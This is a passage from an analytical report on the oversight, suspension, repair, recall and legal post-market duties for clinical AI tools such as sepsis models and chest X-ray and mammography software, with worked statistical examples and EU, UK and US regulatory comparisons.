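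Epic's model did not have FDA clearance. American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, on conditions that include letting clinicians check the basis for each recommendation. It was doubtful that a proprietary scoring formula met that condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) now classes a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device, and Epic's model looked only six hours ahead. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software as a Class II, or moderate-risk, device. The invented chest X-ray tool is clearly a device, because it analyses medical images for diagnosis.

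Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems, including Michigan, and it did better than the original at all of them. Michigan had gone back to using the original for alerts before switching to the new version. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, only 13% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold for catching 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a setting copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

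### Who decides

Michigan already had a committee with the power to stop the alerts. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has that power before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides the question into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending its use across a unit, and returning it to service. Each needs its own owner because the decisions differ so much in the speed and evidence they require.

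Whoever is treating the patient can override the device. An emergency doctor who sees a collapsed lung on an X-ray the device didn't flag should treat it without asking anyone's permission. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider (normally the manufacturer) must design a high-risk system so that people can override and interrupt it, and the deployer must assign competent staff to oversee it (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*). An override helps later patients only if the doctor reports it, so Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell the person who reported what happened next.

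Suspending an AI tool affects every patient in the unit, so the person who decides needs to see the whole workload. That person also has to be available at night and at weekends, when a committee won't meet. A sensible arrangement would let the senior radiologist on duty suspend the tool at once and have the committee review the decision within a few days. The radiologist can act on weak evidence. Three clear misses in a week from one scanner would not prove a fault, but they could justify a short suspension while staff reread the images.

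The return to service should be the slowest of the three, and preferably not the decision of the person most inconvenienced by the suspension. The burden of proof also changes. The audit that raises an alarm assumes that the tool is sound until the misses show otherwise. Before bringing the tool back, the hospital should assume that sensitivity is still 80% until the results show otherwise. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of bringing back a tool that is still faulty and wants an 80% chance of approving one whose sensitivity is back at 90%. The number of collapsed lungs it needs is:

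n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 83

At two cases a day, that takes six weeks, compared with five for the alarm. The hospital can go faster if the manufacturer has supplied a corrected version. It already has images of about 70 collapsed lungs on the upgraded scanner from the 35-day audit, so staff can run those through the new version straight away and collect the other 13 in a week. They should not do this if the manufacturer used the same images to correct the model, because the results would look too good.

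Drills and incident reviews can test whether such a protocol works in practice, as Health Data Management suggests. A drill at the hypothetical hospital could simply involve asking the night radiologist to switch the tool off and timing how long it takes.

### Is stopping the safer choice?

Switching off a faulty tool sounds like the cautious option, but it can delay care. At the invented hospital the degraded tool still flags 1.6 of the two daily collapsed lungs. Suppose that a radiologist reads a flagged X-ray within half an hour and the others in the order they arrive. With sensitivity *s* and a wait of *u* hours for an unflagged X-ray, the average wait for a patient with a collapsed lung is:

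average wait = (s × 0.5) + ((1 − s) × u)

The table compares a department that reads ordinary X-rays within four hours with one that takes three days. It assumes that a department changes nothing else when it switches the tool off.

| Wait for an unflagged X-ray | Tool before the upgrade | Tool after the upgrade | Tool switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 51 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours |
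| 3 days | 7 hours 39 minutes | 14 hours 48 minutes | 3 days |

The fault does more damage in the slow department, where each missed case waits three days, compared with four hours in the fast department. But switching the tool off and changing nothing else is also far worse there. For suspension to shorten the average wait, the slow department would have to read every X-ray within about 15 hours, and the fast department within 72 minutes.

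A slow department that found the extra radiologists could keep the tool on and read all 100 X-rays the same day, which is almost the same work with the tool on or off. The 1.6 cases the tool flags would still be read first, and the 0.4 it misses would no longer wait for days. When a tool loses sensitivity, the better first response is therefore usually to keep the flags and stop treating unflagged X-rays as less urgent.

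This reasoning assumes that the tool does not make radiologists less careful, which may well be wrong. In the earlier example, radiologists find only half of the collapsed lungs that the tool misses, so after the upgrade 0.2 cases a day, or 73 a year, would get past both. If radiologists working alone missed 5% of collapsed lungs, they would miss 0.1 a day, or about 37 a year. Suspending the tool would then halve the missed cases, but it would slow treatment for the 1.6 a day that the tool still finds. The choice therefore depends on how much the staff rely on the tool, which a hospital has to measure in its own department.

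The case for suspension also depends on the kind of fault. Michigan's alert and the mammography tool whose recall rate tripled both overloaded staff with extra work, and suspension removed or would have removed that work immediately. A tool that misses more cases without obvious signs does not overload staff, and its remaining flags are still useful.

### When the hospital has come to depend on the tool

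The calculation is different if nobody reads the unflagged X-rays. Shojaei and colleagues analyse a prostate MRI system like this, in which the AI makes the final diagnosis on scans it confidently judges free of cancer and radiologists read the rest. At the invented hospital, a tool used this way would leave 146 people a year with an undetected collapsed lung after the upgrade, unless their symptoms brought them back. Stopping is clearly the right clinical decision, but someone would then have to read about 94 more X-rays a day.

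A department that has cut posts may not have the staff to take over an AI tool's work when the tool is switched off. Shojaei and colleagues cite a study in which filtering out the straightforward scans saved radiologists 12.5% of their prostate MRI work. If a hospital reduced its staff to match, switching the tool off would give the remaining radiologists 14% more to read, since 1 ÷ 0.875 is 1.14. They might manage that for a week, but are unlikely to manage it for the six weeks that a proper return to service could take.

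There is little evidence on this kind of dependence. The clearest comes from the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, who wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. These were large, well-equipped health systems, and the tool only warned staff without replacing anyone. A hospital that has let software take over part of the reading probably depends on it more.

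Planning for suspension therefore starts with the staffing decision. Before a hospital counts on savings from the tool, it can list who would read the extra images during a suspension, how soon they could start and what they would cost, including any outside reading service. It could also switch the tool off for one randomly chosen day a month. This would keep staff practised at working without it and give the hospital X-ray reports that the tool had not influenced.

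### When a change makes the hospital a manufacturer

Warning staff, adding a second reading, excluding a scanner and suspending the tool change how or whether a hospital uses a device, but not the device itself. If a hospital alters the device beyond a certain point, the law treats the hospital as the manufacturer.

Under Article 16 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a person or organisation takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in use, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance with the rules. The threshold for modifications is low because a possible effect on compliance is enough. A hospital that took on these obligations would need technical documentation, clinical evidence and a post-market surveillance system, and for most diagnostic AI it would also need certification from an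 independent body.

Under Article 5(5), devices that a health institution makes and uses itself are exempt from most of the regulation, but not from its general safety and performance requirements. The institution must work under a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review its clinical experience with it. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs, which is difficult when it is modifying a product it has just bought. The article refers to modification as well as manufacture, so it can probably cover an altered commercial device, but a hospital would be unwise to assume so without legal advice.

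Article 25 of the AI Act sets a similar test. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or makes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The original provider must then cooperate, including by giving reasonable technical access. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices, and Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on modifying systems is still limited.

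In the United States, the FDA defines a remanufacturer as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. In guidance from 2024, the agency considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing, but not the installation of the manufacturer's own updates. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice are exempt from registration. The FDA's policy on mobile medical apps extends this exemption to colleagues in a group practice, but it is unsettled whether a hospital could rely on the exemption for a model used on all its patients.

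The regulation of software that hospitals develop themselves is also uncertain. The PAIR Center's *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters*, an undated commentary from the University of Pennsylvania, noted that no federal standards existed for prediction tools that hospitals build. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these systems should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

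In Great Britain, the device regulations have largely not applied to devices that a hospital makes and uses within its own legal entity, because these are not placed on the market. But a hospital that alters a commercial device takes on more responsibility for it.

Retraining on local data is a useful test of these rules. Epic designed the second version of its sepsis model to be retrained this way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, did it. Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits. It then ran the model silently on 198,494 later visits before considering clinical use. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology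 reporter, that this "built-in localization" is meant to deal with differences between sites.

If a regulated device worked in this way, and the regulator had assessed local training as part of the manufacturer's process, a hospital that did the training would be carrying out a step in that process. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan could cover it. If the invented hospital instead retrained the chest X-ray model on images from its new scanner without the manufacturer, it would change the device's performance in a way nobody had assessed. That would very probably make it a manufacturer under Article 16 and a remanufacturer in the United States. Similarly, moving the threshold within the range the instructions allow is ordinary use, but moving it outside that range is a modification.

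A hospital that receives the tool's raw scores might try to avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged and writing a small program that flags every X-ray scoring above a lower threshold. This would hardly improve its legal position, because the program would determine which patients get an urgent reading and so could itself count as a device made by the hospital.

The other test case is a new patient group. If a tool is authorised only for adults, a doctor who runs a single child's X-ray through it is using it outside its intended purpose. American law generally leaves such choices to the doctor, while in Europe they fall mainly under national rules on professional practice, and the doctor carries more of the responsibility. A hospital that routes every child's X-ray to the tool has made a standing decision about what the device is for. In the EU, that looks much more like a change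 of intended purpose under Article 16, although the regulation draws no exact line between one doctor's choice and a hospital's policy. In the United States, the hospital is less likely to count as a remanufacturer, because routing more images to the software does not alter it.

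## Which fixes need the manufacturer?

A hospital can add readers, exclude a scanner or switch a tool off, but none of these makes the model better at finding collapsed lungs. Repairing the device requires data and access that normally only the manufacturer has, and often the agreement of a regulator or certifying body.

### What the manufacturer holds

The manufacturer controls the model's weights, the numbers set in training that the model uses to turn an image into a score. A hospital that runs the software on its own servers may have a copy of the weights, but usually a locked one that it has no right to alter.

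The software also computes a raw score for every X-ray, even where the hospital sees only a flag. The manufacturer can log and study all these scores if the software runs as a cloud service, but software on a hospital's servers may send nothing back unless the hospital agrees.

The manufacturer uses training images to build the model, tuning images to choose between candidate versions, and test images to measure how well the chosen version performs. It must never train the model on the test images, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, according to the FDA guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). The manufacturer's records should show which scanners and patients the training images came from.

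The manufacturer knows what changed in each release, which version each hospital runs, and what every customer has complained about. Complaints alone are weak evidence, because hospitals cannot report faults they have not noticed. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers whether they collate incidents from all their sites and report them to customers.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the invented hospital's 35-day audit finds that the tool missed 14 of 70 collapsed lungs. Staff know that the scanner changed, but they cannot be sure that this caused the extra misses. The same result could come from a new version of the tool released that month, collapsed lungs that were smaller than usual, or image-routing software that had started compressing the X-rays. Rereading the 14 missed X-rays is of limited help because the tool would have missed about seven of them even when working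 normally, and staff cannot tell which seven.

With the hospital's images, reports and upgrade date, the manufacturer can rule out causes in turn:

1. It runs the 14 X-rays through the same version in its own laboratory. If the scores differ from those at the hospital, something in the installation is altering the images.
2. It runs them through the previous release. If the old version finds clearly more of the collapsed lungs, the new release is the likely cause.
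3. It plots the scores by date and scanner. A sudden change on the day of the upgrade, on that scanner only, points to the scanner.
4. It looks at other hospitals with the same scanner software. If their scores changed too, the fault affects more than one hospital and the other customers need to know.
5. It checks whether the training data included images from that scanner software. A gap there does not prove the cause, but it makes the explanation more plausible.

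The first two steps work only if the manufacturer has kept every release and can reproduce its results. González and colleagues list this among the requirements that US and EU rules now place on models that change over time.

### The Scottish mammography upgrade

The Royal College's mammography upgrade case comes from research on breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. The researchers took mammograms from 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Screening had detected cancer in 450 of them. The researchers analysed the images with Mia, a commercial AI tool that gives each woman's images a score from 0 to 1. The manufacturer ran Mia inside a secure computing facility, where it could not see the women's diagnoses.

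Mia ranked the images well, scoring a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it about 95% of the time. But at the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5% the screening service had recalled. The manufacturer had trained and tested Mia on images from several makes of machine, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the model used here, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

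The researchers then gave the manufacturer a sample of the images with their outcomes, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the manufacturer calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers applied it, they saw a second problem. On four of the five machines, the monthly recall rate jumped at a particular date, from between 8.3% and 13.2% to between 23.8% and 38.6%.

The image files record the mammography machine's software version, and the jumps matched an upgrade from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia had not changed. A change in the women screened could hardly explain the pattern, because the upgrades happened on different dates and the first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed in a similar range (3.8% to 6.9% before, 2.5% to 7.9% after).

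A single threshold based on a mixture of old and new images suited neither kind, so the manufacturer set two, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. Few cancers had yet been found on the upgraded machines, so the researchers had to supply 35 more cases from one of them. They then tested the new thresholds on 45,444 women whose images the manufacturer had not used to set them.

| 45,444 women, 303 with cancer | Preset threshold | Two new thresholds | First human reader |
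| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The repair avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. The 13% recall rate was still above the 9% limit in British screening standards, and the manufacturer recommends using Mia alongside human readers. The result for the upgraded software is also less certain than it appears in the table, because only 66 of the 450 cancers were from after the upgrade.

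The researchers were analysing stored images, so no clinical team caught the change and no woman's care depended on it. Appendix D of the Royal College's guide instead presents this as a case from live use, in which staff noticed the recall rate triple to nearly half. The appendix also merges two findings. The figure of nearly half was the recall rate at the preset threshold over the whole three years, before and after the upgrade. The tripling appeared only after the researchers had applied the first new threshold.

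The appendix also reports that the recalibrated tool kept a high sensitivity for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Mia would have flagged 47 of 138 (34%), which is useful because the human readers had missed all of them, but is not high sensitivity. The Royal College's advice to recalibrate for each software version still follows from the data, but the College's account gives no evidence that staff would spot such a change quickly in live use.

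Other evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to Mia. When Kelly and colleagues tested Google's system on older British mammograms, it recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those screened on an earlier Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 British machines in 2026, found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit did not measure how any AI tool performed on these machines, but a manufacturer that set one threshold for the whole country would be taking a risk.

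The Scottish service may not have been able to fix the threshold by itself. The researchers thought many centres would struggle to gather enough data or would lack the expertise, and suggested using national datasets to set thresholds. Grampian had three years of outcomes but still had too few cancer cases.

### Resetting the threshold at the invented hospital

Recalibration adjusts the threshold or the scores without changing the model. After the scanner upgrade, the hypothetical tool's sensitivity is 80%. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold to restore sensitivity to 90%, specificity falls from 95% to 90%, and the tool wrongly flags an average of 9.8 of the 98 healthy patients each day.

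| Average day | Before the upgrade | After it, old threshold | After it, lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Missed collapsed lungs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| False flags | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| All flags | 6.7 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 25% | 16% |

The lower threshold finds 73 more collapsed lungs a year and adds about 1,800 false flags, or roughly 25 for each extra case. Many departments would accept this for a few months if a flag only moves an X-ray up the reading list, but if each flag calls a doctor away from another patient, staff might soon start to ignore the flags.

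A new threshold does not fully restore the old performance because of how the upgrade changed the scores. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients each follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% when the diseased patients' scores fall by 0.44 standard deviations. If the healthy patients' scores had fallen by the same amount, specificity would have risen from 95% to 98%, and false flags would have dropped from 4.9 to 1.8 a day. Lowering the threshold by that amount would then have undone the damage entirely.

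But false flags at the invented hospital stayed at 4.9 a day, so the healthy patients' scores did not change. The two groups' scores now overlap more, and no threshold can separate them as well as before. A new threshold was enough for Google's system in London, which still ranked the images well, but it recovered only part of the sensitivity the Swiss tool had lost on Philips images.

The number of confirmed cases limits how precisely anyone can set the threshold. With 70 collapsed lungs, a threshold that appears to give 90% sensitivity could have a true sensitivity from about 83% to 97%. With 200, as in the Scottish sample, the range narrows to about 86% to 94%. The invented hospital would take 100 days to collect 200 cases. If ten hospitals had the same upgraded scanner, the manufacturer could collect them in ten days.

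### Retraining

When the scores of healthy and diseased patients overlap too much, the manufacturer has to retrain the model on images like the new ones. It collects X-rays from the upgraded scanner, has experts label them, trains a new version and tests it on separate data. The invented hospital's 70 cases of collapsed lung could not be used for both training and testing. The FDA prefers test data from other hospitals, so a manufacturer needs several sites with the new scanner software.

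Retraining can also make the model worse on images from other scanners if the manufacturer simply continues training it on the new images, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in a sample of the old images reduces the problem. But González and colleagues point out that the old images may no longer be available, because privacy law can require a company to delete them. They add that retraining a very large model from scratch can take too much computation.

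Even after a successful retraining, the manufacturer faces a difficult choice if the new version is better for some patients and worse for others. A version that raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% on the new scanner but lowered it from 90% to 88% on all other scanners would help the invented hospital and harm most of the rest. If one hospital in 50 had the new scanner and each hospital saw two patients a day with the condition, the other 49 would together lose almost two correct flags a day, while that hospital would gain 0.2. The manufacturer could release the new version only to the hospital that needs it, but it would then have to maintain and monitor two models.

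### Going back, narrowing the use, warning and recalling

**Returning to an earlier release** is the quickest repair when a new release has caused the fault. The manufacturer needs a working copy of the old version, and the hospital's system must still be able to run it. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) lists this among the safeguards for high-risk uses of generative AI, and it makes as much sense for image-reading tools. It would not help the invented hospital, because its AI tool never changed.

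Going back to the older version also means losing whatever the new release improved, and the older version is not always more accurate. In the Royal College's lung-nodule case, the audit showed that the two versions disagreed but not which was right. Mixing versions is also a risk for patients whom doctors follow over several years, because a nodule could appear to have grown when different versions measured the two scans. The safest course is to measure both scans with the same version.

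**Narrowing the intended purpose** removes a use in which the device no longer works well enough. The manufacturer could state that the chest X-ray tool is not for images from the new scanner software until it has a corrected version. Deciding what to exclude requires results broken down by scanner and patient group. A hospital can exclude a scanner for its own patients, but only the manufacturer can change the device's intended purpose for every site.

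**A warning to all users** can go out before anyone has found the cause. To send it, the manufacturer needs an accurate list of customers and the version each one runs. If it sells through a platform company, that company may hold the list.

In device law, a **recall** means that the manufacturer corrects or removes products already in use. This is unrelated to recalling women after a mammogram. A software recall is often a fix that the manufacturer installs remotely. EU and British rules use the wider term "field safety corrective action."

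The regulatory steps depend more on the type of repair than on the country. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body certifies most diagnostic AI and must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. Approved bodies do this work in Great Britain, which also accepts many devices certified under EU rules.

| Repair | United States | EU and Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
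| Recalibration | New submission to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved change plan covers it | Certifying body's approval if the change could affect safety or performance |
| Retraining | As above, and the change will usually be significant | As above, and approval will usually be necessary |
| Return to an earlier release | Usually no new submission if the FDA has already authorised that version, but a report if the aim is to reduce a health risk | Usually no new certificate if the old one still covers that version, but a field safety corrective action if the aim is safety |
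| Narrower intended purpose | New labelling, sometimes with a submission | New instructions, and notice to the certifying body |
| Warning to users | May count as a recall | Field safety notice to users, with a copy to the authorities |
| Recall | Report to the FDA, which grades the recall by the risk to health | Report to the national authority, which in the UK is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |

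A change that falls below these limits still has to go through the manufacturer's quality system, which records the reason for the change and the tests that support it.

### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan is meant to shorten this process. Under section 515C, added to US device law in December 2022, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance for AI devices, replacing a December 2024 version. The guidance applies to the 510(k) route, the De Novo route for new types of lower-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

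A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

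The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, explains how to use a plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan's description lists the change, then whether it has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance targets. If both are true, it can release the change and record it. Otherwise, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review.

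A plan can allow adjustments that differ between sites. The manufacturer must specify whether each change is global (the same for every device) or local (different for particular clinical sites or patients). According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's summary, the manufacturer must justify treating sites differently. The plan must also state how often to expect changes and whether software will make them automatically or a person will take part.

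For the invented tool, a plan could let the manufacturer reset the threshold at any hospital whose scanner or scanner software changes. The protocol might require testing on 200 confirmed collapsed lungs and 2,000 healthy X-rays from the changed scanner, and allow release only if the new threshold reaches at least 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The lower threshold reaches 90% on both measures, so it fails on specificity. The manufacturer could not release it under the plan, even if the hospital wanted it as a stopgap, and would need either a retrained version that the plan covers or a new submission. A looser target of 88% specificity would have allowed the change, but it would also have let the manufacturer double the false flags without further review.

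Local changes also make monitoring harder. If 50 hospitals use 50 thresholds, the manufacturer can no longer compare their flag rates directly, and it can learn little from a complaint without a record of the setting in use that day. Hospitals should at least know that a plan exists. Healthcare Dive reported that the device's labelling should say so and explain that users may need to install updates.

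The European position is less settled, although González and colleagues present the American and EU systems as following the same idea. Under the AI Act, when a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. According to Armoundas and Singh, the Act treats devices in Class IIa and above as high-risk because a notified body has to assess them, and most diagnostic software falls into those classes. But the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices, and the Medical Device Regulation was written without an equivalent of section 515C. A manufacturer should therefore expect its notified body to examine a significant change when it happens.

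In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published guiding principles for these plans, under which a plan should be limited in scope, based on evidence and transparent to users. The principles do not exempt a manufacturer from review under British device law. A forum of device regulators that includes the US, the EU and the UK has since completed a technical document on how agencies could adopt the plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. This may bring the three systems closer together, but the forum cannot change national law.

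### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

The best count of AI device recalls comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). There were fewer than 182 separate problems, because one fault that affected three devices counted three times.

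Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 14 involved physical hazards and 13 biochemical ones, as the list includes machines that contain AI as well as stand-alone software. Of all the recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, and 8.2% within five.

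Among recalled devices, those with no reported clinical validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for those with some validation. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. This fits the idea that more testing before sale would catch faults, but the study was observational, and weaker companies or products might both test less and fail more. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference could also arise because large companies have more units in use and better systems for finding faults.

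These numbers are weak evidence about drift. The database classifies causes too broadly to show how many of the 109 errors followed a change in scanners or patients, and the study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. A fault like the one at the invented hospital might never enter the database, because the manufacturer could treat it as a local settings problem. A low recall rate could therefore mean that devices are working well or that nobody is checking them. Most of the devices were also fairly new, so the longer-term figures will probably change.

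### When the manufacturer is slow or disappears

Repairs can take a long time. When Lee and colleagues finished their count, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall does not always mean that a device is still faulty, because the FDA closes the file only once it is satisfied with the manufacturer's efforts. But at the invented hospital, each month of waiting leads to about six more missed collapsed lungs unless the hospital takes its own precautions.

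Some of the delay is outside the manufacturer's control. González and colleagues report that in July 2023, only seven of 35 European notified bodies in one survey offered an audit within a year. They also note that small start-ups selling through larger platforms have trouble paying for re-approval and may postpone updates. They think a hospital must stop using a deteriorating product until the update arrives. That is too strict for a tool like the one in the invented example, which remains useful if radiologists read the unflagged X-rays promptly.

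If a manufacturer refuses to act, a hospital can report the fault to the regulator. The FDA, EU national authorities and the MHRA can require corrective action, although most recalls are formally voluntary. A regulator will want evidence of a risk to patients, and one hospital with 14 missed cases may struggle to persuade it.

A manufacturer may also withdraw a product because it sells badly. In the EU, since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying a device must normally give six months' notice to the authorities and to the hospitals it supplies directly, if stopping could cause serious harm. Losing a tool that only reorders a reading list may not meet that condition.

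If the manufacturer goes out of business, a cloud tool may stop working overnight. Software on the hospital's own servers might continue to run, but nobody would investigate complaints, fix security holes or adapt it to a new scanner. If another company bought the product, it could take over the 510(k) clearance in the United States, but it would have to arrange its own certification in the EU, where a certificate names a particular manufacturer.

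A hospital that had obtained a copy of the weights would still be missing the training data, the test data and the authorisation.

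## What does the law require of each party once the device is in use?

Most legal duties fall on the manufacturer because it holds the authorisation. But its deadlines start only when it learns of a problem, and the hospital can usually find out first. Whether a hospital must look for faults and report them depends on the country, and in the EU it will also depend on when the tool first went on sale.

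### The manufacturer's duties under EU device law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sets out the manufacturer's post-market duties in Articles 83 to 89. The manufacturer must collect data on the device's quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. It must also follow a written surveillance plan, use the data to update its risk assessment and instructions, and correct the problems it finds.

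The manufacturer must also write a periodic safety update report covering whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, what the clinical follow-up found, how many devices it has sold and roughly who uses them. It must update the report at least once a year for Class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for Class IIa devices. The hypothetical chest X-ray tool would probably fall into Class IIa or IIb. The report goes to the certifying body and, on request, to the authorities. The regulation gives hospitals no right to see it, so the hypothetical hospital could not use it to check whether other sites had trouble with the same scanner.

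Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. In device law, an incident includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, a definition quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on AI incidents. A fall in accuracy can therefore count even when the software runs without errors. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether to report must still do so, and can send an incomplete report first.

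Suppose the invented hospital finishes its audit 35 days after the scanner upgrade and tells the manufacturer the next day. The manufacturer then has until day 51 to report, or day 46 if a patient has died. By day 51 the tool has missed about 20 collapsed lungs, ten more than it would have missed without the fault. If the hospital doesn't share its audit, the manufacturer's 15-day reporting period may never start.

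It is less clear whether every missed case is an incident. In their case study of the prostate MRI system that rules out cancer without a radiologist, Shojaei and colleagues treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant cancer as one. By that definition, the invented tool would have caused 73 incidents a year before the scanner upgrade, even though it was working as its manufacturer promised. The regulation does not require individual reports of expected side-effects if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them. A known rate of missed cases arguably qualifies for that exemption, but an unexplained fall from 90% to 80% does not.

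Article 88 covers incidents that are not serious individually. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could make the risks unacceptable. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, which can greatly affect how quickly a fault is detected. A plan that pooled the results of 50 hospitals could take years to detect the fault at the invented hospital, while a plan that analysed each hospital separately could find it in weeks, provided the hospital sent its data.

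After a serious incident, the manufacturer must investigate and assess the risk. Except in an emergency, it must tell the authorities about a field safety corrective action before carrying it out. It must also send users a field safety notice explaining the fault and how to respond. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that could hide the cause. Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to avoid local fixes during this period too. Moving the threshold could damage the evidence, though adding a second reader would not, so the invented hospital should save its settings, images and logs before it changes anything.

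Articles 83 to 89 require EU countries to "encourage and enable" health professionals, users and patients to report incidents, but they do not oblige the hospital to report them or to monitor the device. Some countries, including Germany and France, go further and legally require professional users to report serious incidents. An authority that receives such a report must pass it to the manufacturer, which must explain why if it does not consider the incident serious. This gives a hospital a way to get an answer from a manufacturer that has ignored it.

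These deadlines may become longer. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would give manufacturers 30 days to report less critical serious incidents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Manufacturers would have to update safety reports for Class IIb devices after the first year and then every two years, and for Class IIa devices only when necessary. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

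### The AI Act's duties on hospitals

The AI Act fills part of this gap by giving deployers duties of their own. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the online text of the main provision, a hospital using a high-risk system must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign trained, competent people to oversee the system
- make sure that the input data it controls suit the system's intended purpose
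- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the manufacturer
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authority, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
- tell the manufacturer immediately about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities

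In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies.

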